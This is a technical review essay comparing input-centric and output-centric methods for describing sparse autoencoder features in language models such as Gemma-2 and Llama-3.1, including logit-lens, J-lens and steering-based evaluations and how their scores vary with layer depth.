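The identity term in this sum is what the feature itself adds to the stream. Each $G_k$ is one later layer's response to that addition, and the products are layers' responses to other layers' responses. VocabProj keeps only the identity, so it gives the feature's direct effect on the logits. TokenChange runs all the later layers and measures the total effect.

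Depth matters because VocabProj keeps only one of the terms we get by multiplying out $J$, and the number of terms grows with the number of layers remaining. After layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B, where the gaming feature is, two layers remain and there are four terms. After layer 0, 25 layers remain and there are about 34 million terms. This count doesn't measure how large the omitted terms are. Later layers might barely respond to a particular early feature, in which case VocabProj would still describe it well, but there are many more layers that could respond.

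A two-dimensional case with two tokens shows how the results can differ. The tokens come from an example by Liu and colleagues, in which a feature activates on words for cats and promotes words such as "cute". Let the decoder direction be $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$, and let the unembedding vectors be $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "cute". One later layer responds to $\mathbf{d}$ by adding $(-0.5, 2)$.

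VocabProj multiplies $\mathbf{d}$ by the two token vectors and gets 1 for "cat" and 0 for "cute", so it ranks "cat" first. In an actual run, the final stream changes by $(1, 0) + (-0.5, 2) = (0.5, 2)$. The logit of "cute" rises by 2 and that of "cat" by only 0.5, so TokenChange would rank "cute" first. Without the later layer, both methods would give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "cute".

The total effect can also depend on the text. If the later layer responds in only half of the prompts, the average change is $(0.75, 1)$, and "cute" is still the top token. If it responds in a quarter of them, the average is $(0.875, 0.5)$, and "cat" is the top token. TokenChange on random prompts would then give the same top token as VocabProj, even if the layer responded every time the feature was active in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' choice of prompts avoids this problem.

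Through attention, a change at one token can also reach the final stream at every later position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, while the direct effect stays at the position where the feature is active. In the sentence "The bidding for the house turned into a war", an early feature on "bidding" might help the model predict "war", but only if a later layer carries the information forward to "a". VocabProj measures what the feature adds to the prediction of the word right after "bidding", which is "for". If a feature serves only to inform later positions, its direct effect may be meaningless.

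The formula with $J$ holds for small changes. At the strengths researchers use for steering, a layer's response may no longer be proportional to $a$. TokenChange does not assume proportionality, but its result depends on the clamping value, and a high value may cause changes that the feature never causes at its normal activation.

After the last layer, $J$ is the identity, so the direct and total effects differ only in the final normalisation. VocabProj normalises $\mathbf{d}$ alone, whereas the model normalises the whole stream after $a\,\mathbf{d}$ is added. If adding $a\,\mathbf{d}$ makes the stream larger, normalisation shrinks the contribution of everything that was already there. This can change the logits of unrelated tokens in TokenChange, but not in VocabProj.

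### Why early projections repeat the input

In the toy case, VocabProj returned "cat" for a feature that activates on cats. Liu and colleagues describe the same thing in real features. They write that in early layers, the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the projection can repeat what the activating text already shows. In late layers, the projection comes closer to the actual effect of steering. In the middle layers, they write, neither the activating text nor the projection reliably describes the effect by itself. They give no figures for how often any of this happens.

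In the first layers, the residual stream contains little more than the embedding of the current token. A feature that activates on "cat" will tend to have a decoder direction close to the embedding of "cat", because it helps rebuild a vector that is mostly that embedding. Gemma 2 uses the same vector for "cat" in its unembedding matrix, so the dot product between the decoder direction and the unembedding vector is high. We should therefore expect "cat" near the top of the list whether or not the model is more likely to write "cat" when the feature is active.

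Liu and colleagues describe a feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on Mswati III, the king of Eswatini, and on Swaziland, the country's former name. When they amplified the feature, it promoted tokens including "Prince", "Royal" and "King". In layer 6, a feature for trucks promoted "load", "freight" and "sleeper". A projection that returned only the names of the king and his country, or more words for trucks, would describe these effects poorly, even though it would fit the inputs.

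This makes VocabProj's scores harder to interpret. Its descriptions of early-layer features may do reasonably well on an input-based test and badly on an output-based test because they repeat the activating tokens.

Besides repeating the input, an early projection can return unrelated tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to use directions that match the unembedding matrix $W_U$. A direction that means "royalty" in layer 8 may therefore be close to a random set of tokens in $W_U$. Belrose and colleagues (2023), whose work the paper summarises, found that the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart, and that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely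 on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### Lenses that correct for depth

The problem is that VocabProj replaces the later layers with the identity, so an obvious remedy is to approximate them better. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din et al., 2024) replaces a stretch of layers with a linear transformation. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens has one matrix $A_\ell$ and one offset $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ for each layer, trained so that the prediction from $A_\ell\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_\ell$ matches the model's final output.

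The tuned lens takes a whole activation vector, but one can adapt it to a single feature. Adding $a\,\mathbf{d}$ to the input changes the lens's result by $a\,A_\ell\,\mathbf{d}$, since the offset cancels. One could therefore project $A_\ell\,\mathbf{d}$ instead of $\mathbf{d}$.

This would not necessarily give the feature's effect, because $A_\ell$ is trained to predict the final output from anything in the stream that correlates with it. If texts about cats often contain a separate signal for "cute", the lens may learn to associate the "cat" direction with "cute", even if the "cat" direction has no influence on whether the model outputs that word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a related objection, that when a model has to work through an intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer.

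Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate the later layers' responses directly. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the $J$ from the derivation above, averaged over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at position $t'$. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions with $t' \geq t$. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, and the lens applies the usual normalisation and unembedding to $J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}$. Because the average includes later positions, it also covers effects that attention carries forward, such as the one from "bidding" to "war". The general results stayed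 the same when the researchers left out later positions or held the attention patterns fixed.

For a feature, the corrected version of VocabProj would be

$$\mathbf{w}_J = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}).$$

In the toy case, $J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}$ is $(0.5, 2)$, and the list starts with "cute". Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so once someone has estimated $J_\ell$, multiplying by it adds less than 1% to the compute for each projection. Neuronpedia already offers the J-lens for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

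Researchers have used the J-lens on directions as well as on activation vectors. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies it to directions that represent a model's persona. The researchers take the dot product of each direction with every token's J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest results. They also look for a small set of J-lens vectors that add up to approximately the same direction. Both steps would work unchanged on an SAE feature's decoder direction, but there seems to be no published test of whether including a correction such as $J_\ell$ in the projection improves descriptions of SAE features.

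The improvement would probably be largest in the middle of a model. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts the J-lens's useful range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a 26-layer model, the same range would start at about layer 10. It would include the middle layers, where Liu and colleagues consider the projection unreliable, but not the early layers, where projections repeat the input.

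The noise in early layers could mean that early features have no consistent effect on the output, but it could also come from the averaging. If a feature promotes "king" in one text and "chess" in another, the average contains a little of both. This explanation fits a finding mentioned in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay the same across positions and contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes another source of error, which is that the averaged Jacobian is biased because the layers are nonlinear.

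A later variant, the R-Lens, calculates the derivatives differently so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. *U-Space* reports that the R-Lens gives cleaner results in earlier layers. However, *U-Space*'s own experiments on where uncertainty arises in a model showed no improvement in those layers, and the curves for the two lenses were strongly correlated. These experiments covered only one task and did not involve SAE features, but they are a reason not to assume that a better lens will make early features easy to describe.

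### Effects that are hard to express in tokens

VocabProj and TokenChange both produce a list of tokens, so they can only describe what such a list can convey. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to struggle with features that have no natural expression in words, such as positional features. For example, a feature might be active on the first ten tokens of every text and help later layers keep track of position. Its decoder direction still has a dot product with every token vector, so VocabProj returns the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The explainer then writes a sentence about these tokens, with nothing in the result to show that the list is meaningless.

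Other features may clearly affect the output in every text but promote different tokens each time. For example, a feature that makes the model repeat a name from earlier in the text might promote "Anna" in one prompt and "Tokyo" in another. TokenChange averages over 32 prompts, so each name gets only a small share of the change, and the top tokens may have little to do with copying. VocabProj cannot detect the effect because the effect depends on attention in later layers. MaxAct might do better if the activating texts all contain a name that is about to be repeated.

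Correcting for depth does not remove this limit. The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which Gurnee and colleagues list as a shortcoming because many concepts take more than one token to write. They describe extensions for longer words and phrases, but a position in the text or an instruction to copy would still have no vector. If features that represent such things are more common in some layers, output-centric descriptions will do worse there, even when the method measures the total effect correctly.

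## Which kind of description scores better, and at which layers?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on a feature's inputs did better on tests of inputs and descriptions based on its effects did better on tests of effects, as one would expect. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, the input-based method MaxAct still did best on tests of inputs, but the effect-based methods had little or no lead on tests of effects. The only trend with depth that the team describes is that VocabProj does worse on tests of effects in early layers and gradually improves in later ones.

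### Intervention scoring

Tests of this kind go back to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced intervention scoring, a score for effects. The researchers wanted to describe "output features", whose effect on the text is easy to put into words even when their inputs are not. One example, from layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but those places have no simple description. The researchers argue that describing such a feature by its inputs means approximating everything the model computes before it, while its effect may stay simple even in a very capable model.

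To score a description, they have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. Another language model, the scorer, then reads the continuations and gives the probability of the description after each one. With $\mathbf{x}$ for a prompt, $\mathbf{i}$ for a continuation under the intervention, $\mathbf{g}$ for a normal one and $\mathbf{z}$ for the description, the score is

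$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{g})\big]\Big].$$

Suppose the log-probability of "words about reputation" is −20 after normal text and −17 after steered text. The score is then 3, so the description is about 20 times more likely after the steered text. A description unrelated to the effect should score close to zero, because the two values should be about equal. The team used 40 prompts per feature, 10 as evidence for the explainer and 30 for scoring.

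Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights, especially under stronger interventions. Descriptions of the trained features also scored higher than randomly assigned descriptions. These controls suggest that the score measures something real about the features, at least in layer 32 of 42, the only layer for which Paulo and colleagues show intervention scores.

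They also found a "slight negative correlation" between intervention scores and fuzzing scores, which later papers cite. Each feature had two descriptions, one based on its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one based on its effects and scored by intervention. Features with poor input-centric descriptions, such as the reputation feature, therefore tended to have slightly better output-centric ones. The correlation does not mean that a description that fits the inputs well is likely to fit the effects badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a negative correlation with several input-centric scores, but the 2025 conference version reports it only for fuzzing.

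The same study reports input-centric scores for more layers. These were lower in the first few layers and then stayed constant with depth, whereas the scores of GPT-2 XL neurons fell. Because the study reports intervention scores for only one layer, it can't show whether the scores of effect descriptions change differently with depth.

### Testing one description in two ways

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled features from every layer and tested each description on both inputs and effects. They used two sizes of Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B (16,000 and 65,000 features), the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B (32,000), and two sizes of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small (32,000 and 128,000). Some of these SAEs represent the residual stream and others the MLP layers. They drew 40 random features per layer from each SAE, for a total of 4,160 features for Gemma, 2,560 for Llama and 2,880 for GPT-2.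 They also tested 80 MLP neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

The team took its MaxAct descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia. To check these, it wrote new descriptions for 1,080 features, and the new ones passed the input-based test about as often as Neuronpedia's (48% versus 46%).

In the input-based evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The model being studied then processes all ten. The activation of a sentence is the highest value at any of its tokens, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five:

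$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}}.$$

A description can pass because of a single sentence. If the feature's activations on the first five sentences are 0, 0, 12, 0 and 0, their average is 2.4, and the description passes if the feature is inactive on the other five. This makes it easier for overly broad descriptions to pass. For example, "the word stop" could pass for a feature that activates only on "don't stop", as long as one of the first five sentences contains that phrase.

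The test is much less lenient when a feature is rarely active. If none of the ten sentences activates it, both averages are zero and the description fails. Chance is therefore not one half. Suppose that a description has nothing to do with a feature, and that each sentence independently has a probability $q$ of activating it. Leaving aside ties above zero, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1-q)^{10}\right].$$

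This is about 5% if $q$ is 1%, and about 33% if $q$ is 10%. It approaches 50% only for features that are active in most sentences. Even a correct description may not help much for those features, because a feature that activates on the word "the", for example, will be active in both sets unless the neutral sentences avoid the word. Since layers can differ in how often their features activate, the same pass rate can mean different things at different depths.

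In the output-based evaluation, the model continues three short openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") for up to 25 tokens each while the feature's activation stays fixed at a chosen value. Repeating this at four values, two that amplify the feature and two negative ones that push the output the other way, gives 12 texts. Steering with random features gives two more sets of 12. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then receives the description and all three sets and picks the set that fits best. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

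For example, one feature was described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When the feature was amplified, the model wrote about a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. When it was set to negative values, the model wrote about films, job prices and other things that didn't point to the subject. In a case like this, six of the twelve texts barely help the judge.

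### Matching the strength of steering across layers

Setting features to the same activation value in every layer would be a poor way to compare layers. The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so the same addition is usually a smaller part of the stream in late layers than in early ones. An early addition also passes through more layers that can amplify or dampen it. At the same value, a feature in layer 20 might have no visible effect while a feature in layer 2 makes the text unreadable.

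Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore followed Paulo and colleagues in fixing the size of the effect instead. They measured it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over tokens $t$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For each feature, the team looked for activation values that gave an average divergence of 0.25 and 0.5 over the three openings, with one positive and one negative value for each target. If only two next tokens were possible, each with a probability of 50%, a divergence of 0.25 from the original distribution would correspond to a shift to about 81% and 19%. A divergence of 0.5 would correspond to about 90% and 10%.

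The team chose these targets to make the effects strong enough to notice without damaging the text too much to judge. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features from Gemma-2-2B. The results were similar, but the text got worse. With a feature for purchasing, for example, the model sometimes wrote little except "purchase" repeatedly.

Fixing the divergence makes the effects equally large, but some can still be easier to recognise than others. One feature might reach a divergence of 0.25 by making a few words about hair more likely, and another by moving a little probability to hundreds of unrelated tokens. The judge could identify the first from a description but probably not the second. If early features more often spread their effects over unrelated tokens, they will score lower even at matched strength. That would be a real difference between layers, but not necessarily in how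 well their features can be described.

Matching also hides how strongly each feature affects the model in ordinary use. A feature that barely affects the next token at its usual activation must be set unusually high to reach the target, and the resulting text may not reflect what the feature normally does. This may affect early features that work by passing information to later positions, since the team measured the divergence for only one predicted token.

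### Average scores

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, averaged over all layers, with the input-based score first and the output-based score second. The 95% margins range from about 1 to 3 points. The last two columns show ensembles of all three methods. For the "raw" ensemble, the explainer writes one description from the activating texts and both lists of tokens. The "joined" ensemble puts the three finished descriptions together.

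| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw ensemble | Joined ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
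| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On the input-based test, MaxAct beat VocabProj and TokenChange in every row. Its lead over VocabProj was 6.5 points for Gemma's residual stream and 36 points for Llama's MLP features.

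On the output-based test, output-centric descriptions predicted effects better than MaxAct in some models and sites, but no better, or even worse, in others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they did better across all models and feature types, but their own results include exceptions. VocabProj leads MaxAct by 7 points for Gemma's residual stream and by 9 points for the neurons, but trails it by nearly 8 points for Llama's residual stream. TokenChange leads by 5 to 7 points in both Gemma rows and for the neurons, but is level with MaxAct for the residual streams of Llama and GPT-2.

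One possible reason is that Llama's residual-stream features often produce text about the same subjects that activate them, in which case a description of their inputs would also describe their effects. The low input-based scores in the same row (30.3% for MaxAct) seem to count against this. But those scores could also be low because the features are rarely active on short sentences written for the test, which would make many tests end in a tie at zero.

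The output-based scores also overstate how often the judge can identify the correct set, because it sometimes guesses correctly. If it identifies the correct set in a fraction $r$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is $r + (1-r)/3$. By this estimate, the judge identified the correct set for about 24% of Gemma's residual-stream features from their MaxAct descriptions, 35% from their VocabProj descriptions and 50% from the joined ensemble.

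Descriptions of MLP features scored much lower than those of residual stream features. In Gemma, the MaxAct descriptions of MLP features had an output-based score of 35.1%, with a margin of 2.1 points, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The best method reached 49.9%, compared with 66.9% for the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the stream gradually and may be harder to steer. But they adjusted the strength of every feature until the output changed by the same amount, so a weak effect can't be the whole explanation. The changes from MLP features must also have been harder to match with a description.

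VocabProj's input-based score in Gemma fell even more, from 50.1% for the residual stream to 20.9% for the MLP. Residual-stream features often have output directions close to the tokens that activate them, whereas an MLP SAE represents only what one layer adds. If that layer responds to "bidding" by promoting "war", the explainer can learn little about the input from a list of promoted tokens. This may be why output-centric descriptions can replace MaxAct for the residual stream but not for the MLP.

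The neurons' high input-based scores are not comparable with those of SAE features. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so ties are rare and an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. For an SAE feature active in 1% of sentences, such a description would pass about 5% of the time.

### Combining the methods

For Gemma's residual stream, the raw ensemble had an input-based score of 66.6% and an output-based score of 64.9%. The best single methods reached 56.6% and 56.5%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that a description should draw on both inputs and effects. The ensembles of two methods give a more detailed picture:

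| Evidence for the explainer (Gemma-2-2B, residual stream) | Input-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts and VocabProj's tokens | 66.9% | 52.0% |
| Activating texts and TokenChange's tokens | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| VocabProj's tokens and TokenChange's tokens | 53.1% | 63.0% |

Descriptions based on the two lists of tokens, without any activating text, scored 63.0% on the output-based test, close to the 64.9% for descriptions based on all three kinds of evidence. Most of the gain on this test seems to come from having two accounts of the effect, even though VocabProj's and TokenChange's descriptions are often similar. Each list contains unrelated tokens, so the subject may be easier for the explainer to identify when both lists suggest it.

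The gain on the input-based test is harder to interpret. In GPT-2's MLP layers, VocabProj alone passed in only 6.3% of cases, which suggests that its tokens carry almost no information about inputs. Yet adding them to the activating texts raised the score from 39.7% to 51.2%. The prompt may explain part of this gain. The explainer for the raw ensemble had to write one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what it does, whereas the MaxAct descriptions came from Neuronpedia's own procedure. A fuller description could help Gemini write sentences that activate the feature, regardless of what the tokens contribute. Giving the explainer the new prompt with only the activating texts would test this, but the study did not do so.

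Putting more effort into MaxAct descriptions raised their input-based score but improved their output-based score only slightly. For the Llama neurons, the team included descriptions from the research lab Transluce, which generates several candidates from activating texts and keeps the one with the best simulation score, a measure of how well a description predicts activations. These descriptions had the highest input-based score of any method, 89.8%. Their output-based score was 39.0%, compared with 36.9% for ordinary MaxAct and 45.8% for VocabProj.

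The joined ensemble usually scored best on the output-based test but could score badly on the input-based one. For Gemma's MLP features, it passed the input-based test 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for MaxAct alone, even though it included the full MaxAct description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer, more informative descriptions help on the input-based test and concise ones help on the output-based test. This does not fit the description formats very well, because three joined descriptions are probably longer than one or two sentences. The ensemble may instead lead Gemini to divide its five sentences among three subjects, only one of which activates the feature, whereas the judge in the output-based test can succeed if any of the three descriptions matches the steered text.

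### What the two descriptions have in common

The team compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand, taking half the features from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%, which helps to explain why the methods can complement each other.

The team's example of a pair that is more general on the output side comes from a feature in layer 21. The input side is "bird species and wildlife activities", and the output side is birdwatching and ornithology. The difference is fairly small, and another reader might well have called this pair similar.

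The two descriptions of the layer 19 feature, which MaxAct linked to political events and VocabProj to units of time, make more sense together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the study, lists the words that activate this feature most: "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". The tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". The feature therefore seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year" or "inauguration day". The MaxAct description was also too narrow, since funerals and races are not usually political.

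The team classed the descriptions of another feature in layer 19 as unrelated. MaxAct described it as notable locations, organisations and events, while VocabProj described it as self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. TokenChange's description mentioned variations of the word "general". VocabProj's explainer may have turned a list of words related to "general" into a philosophical theme, in which case part of the mismatch comes from the explainer and not from the feature.

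With 100 features, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the largest group and 7 for the smallest. The team did not break the groups down by layer, so the comparison can't show whether a feature's inputs and effects become more or less alike in later layers.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Two checks with people support using a language model as the judge. In one, three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 features from Gemma and Llama, using VocabProj descriptions. The team left out one student at a time and compared that student's agreement with the other two to the judge's agreement with them. Allowing for its lower cost, the judge did well enough to replace any of the three students.

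In the other check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features for how well they matched the inputs and the effects. MaxAct did better on inputs, VocabProj did better on effects, and the raw ensemble did best on both. VocabProj's lead on effects was smaller than expected, possibly because people have trouble noticing slight changes across many texts. MaxAct may have had an advantage on inputs, since its descriptions came from the same data the raters used to check them.

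Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output-based evaluation as "fairly noisy", and the results for GPT-2 as noisier than the rest. They also found that the output-centric methods and the ensembles are sensitive to the explainer's prompt, so a difference of a few points between two methods could come partly from the prompt's wording.

### Scores by layer

To compare scores by depth, Gur-Arieh and colleagues divided each model's layers into early, middle and late groups and charted every method's scores for each group. Each chart covers only one SAE size, so the samples are smaller than for the overall averages. The table shows the layers in each group and the largest 95% margin of error a score would have from sampling alone.

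| Features | Early | Middle | Late | Features per group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000-feature SAEs, each site | 0–7 | 8–16 | 17–25 | 320–360 | about ±5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 0–9 | 10–20 | 21–31 | 400–440 | about ±5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | 0–9 | 10–20 | 21–31 | 800–880 | about ±3 |

The team considers VocabProj's gradual improvement on the output-based test consistent with earlier work on the logit lens. In discussing the results, they don't claim that MaxAct gets worse with depth or that TokenChange improves in the same way, and they don't name a layer where VocabProj overtakes MaxAct. Readers can't work out that layer from the averages, because a 7-point lead across all of Gemma's residual stream could be spread evenly or come mostly from the late layers.

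The trend could come from the layers that VocabProj leaves out or from early features that have no recognisable effect. TokenChange includes the later layers, so its scores could help distinguish between these explanations. If TokenChange's scores stayed level while VocabProj's rose, the missing layers would be the likely cause. If both rose together, early features would probably be harder to describe with any list of tokens, although TokenChange also has problems, such as averaging over random prompts.

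Sampling alone could produce a gap of about 7.5 points between the early and late groups for one of Gemma's SAEs, so any smaller gap is weak evidence of a trend. Comparisons between methods within a group are somewhat more precise, because both methods describe the same features and part of the sampling error cancels out.

Scores for single layers are much less certain. Each layer of Gemma has 80 residual-stream features with both SAE sizes combined, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Two layers would have to differ by more than 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and comparing many pairs of layers would produce some gaps of that size by chance. These figures account only for the choice of features, and variation in the generated texts and the judge's answers adds more noise.

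Grouping the layers makes the scores more reliable but can hide changes within a group. The early group in Gemma covers layers 0 to 7, nearly a third of the model. Paulo and colleagues found that input-centric scores in Gemma-2-9B stayed level after the first few layers. If scores here rose sharply over the first three layers and then stayed level too, the chart would show only a somewhat lower bar for the early group.

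## Do features themselves turn from detecting inputs to driving outputs?

Arad and colleagues argue that features do shift from detecting inputs to driving outputs. They scored features without using written descriptions and found that in the first half of Gemma 2, a feature's logit-lens tokens mostly match the tokens that activate it, while in the last third they match tokens the feature pushes into the output. This is good evidence about where decoder directions point at each depth. It is weaker evidence about what early features do, because both scores rely on the same logit-lens tokens, and a feature can change the output without promoting any of them.

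### Two scores from one list of tokens

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture a pattern in the text, from output features, which mainly influence which tokens the model generates. They measure both roles using $L_f$, the list of 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature's decoder direction.

The input score compares the list with the tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, the team took between 20 and 100 sentences from Neuronpedia in which it is strongly active, and noted the token with the highest activation in each. With $T_f$ for these tokens, the score is

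$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_f : t \in L_f\}|}{|T_f|}.$$

If the activation peaks on a listed form of "primary" in 37 of 45 sentences, for example, the score is 0.82.

For the output score, the team gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that position. They then found the token $t^*$ from $L_f$ that ranked highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

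$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right) p(t^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

After a neutral prompt, the listed tokens are unlikely without steering, so $P_{\text{normal}}$ is close to zero. The team therefore computes only the steered value, which takes one run of the model.

The rank hardly affects the result, so in practice the output score is the probability of the most likely token on the list. A token with a probability of at least 1% must be among the top 100, and with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. A feature that gives one listed token a probability of 50% scores about 0.5, while a feature that gives ten listed tokens 5% each scores about 0.05, even though both give the list the same total probability.

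### The profile from early to late layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. The features came from Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs, which have about 16,000 features each. In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. From about 66% of the way through the layers, input scores are near zero and output scores rise considerably. Both scores are low in the layers between, roughly 13 to 17 in Gemma-2-2B and 21 to 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

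The table shows some of the features the team chose to illustrate the roles, so it does not show how common each combination is.

| Layer | Subject of the top logit-lens tokens | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | forms of "have" | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 8 | "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| 11 | "engineers" | 0.76 | 0 |
| 16 | "exposure" | 0.80 | 0 |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 19 | "profile" | 0.02 | 0.73 |
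| 22 | "hair" | 0 | 0.81 |

The features from layers 8 and 22 appeared in the "She saw a" example, where steering worked with "hair" but not with "primary". The "exposure" feature in layer 16 still has a high input score, so a single feature can differ a lot from the typical one in its part of the model.

The profile resembles earlier findings about neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) described "prediction neurons", which make a coherent set of tokens more likely. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that these neurons appear after about half of a model's depth, and that early neurons depend more on nearby tokens. Arad and colleagues point out that this work identified prediction neurons from their logit-lens scores, whereas the output score involves an intervention. But the output score still counts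 only logit-lens tokens, so the agreement is not fully independent.

### What a score of zero means

An input score of zero means only that the tokens on which a feature peaks are missing from its list of 20, so the activating text may still explain the feature. Suppose the "hair" feature peaks on "her" and "long" in descriptions of people's looks. Neither word is a form of "hair", so the score is zero, but an explainer with the full passages could easily describe the feature as "places where the text is about to mention hair".

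Liu and colleagues give examples of late features with good input-centric descriptions. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature activates on text about eligibility for programmes and promotes "apply" and "file". Another activates on legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes". Both features' descriptions passed the team's input-based tests, even though the tokens that activate such features may well be missing from their logit-lens lists.

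They also ran DAFI, their agent for describing both sides of a feature, on 100 features from Qwen3-1.7B. In the last layer, an average of 95% of the texts written to fit a feature's description activated the feature, and 89% of the near misses did not. This was the best combined result of the five layers tested. It covers only 20 features, and there are no input scores like Arad's for this model. Still, the result suggests that late features keep their connection to the input, because otherwise good descriptions of what activates them should be hard to find.

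Input scores may fall simply because late layers have to predict the next token. A word seldom follows itself in ordinary text, so a feature that activates on a word and then promotes the same word would usually make the prediction worse. Once decoder directions line up with the tokens the model is about to predict, they will mostly stop lining up with the token it has just read. The input score then drops even if the feature depends on the input as much as before.

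An output score near zero can also have more than one cause. At high strength, the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school", which is a large and recognisable effect. Its output score is nearly zero because the logit lens's list for it is full of forms of "primary". The low score shows that the logit lens gives the wrong tokens for this feature, as it often does in early layers, not that the feature has no effect on the output.

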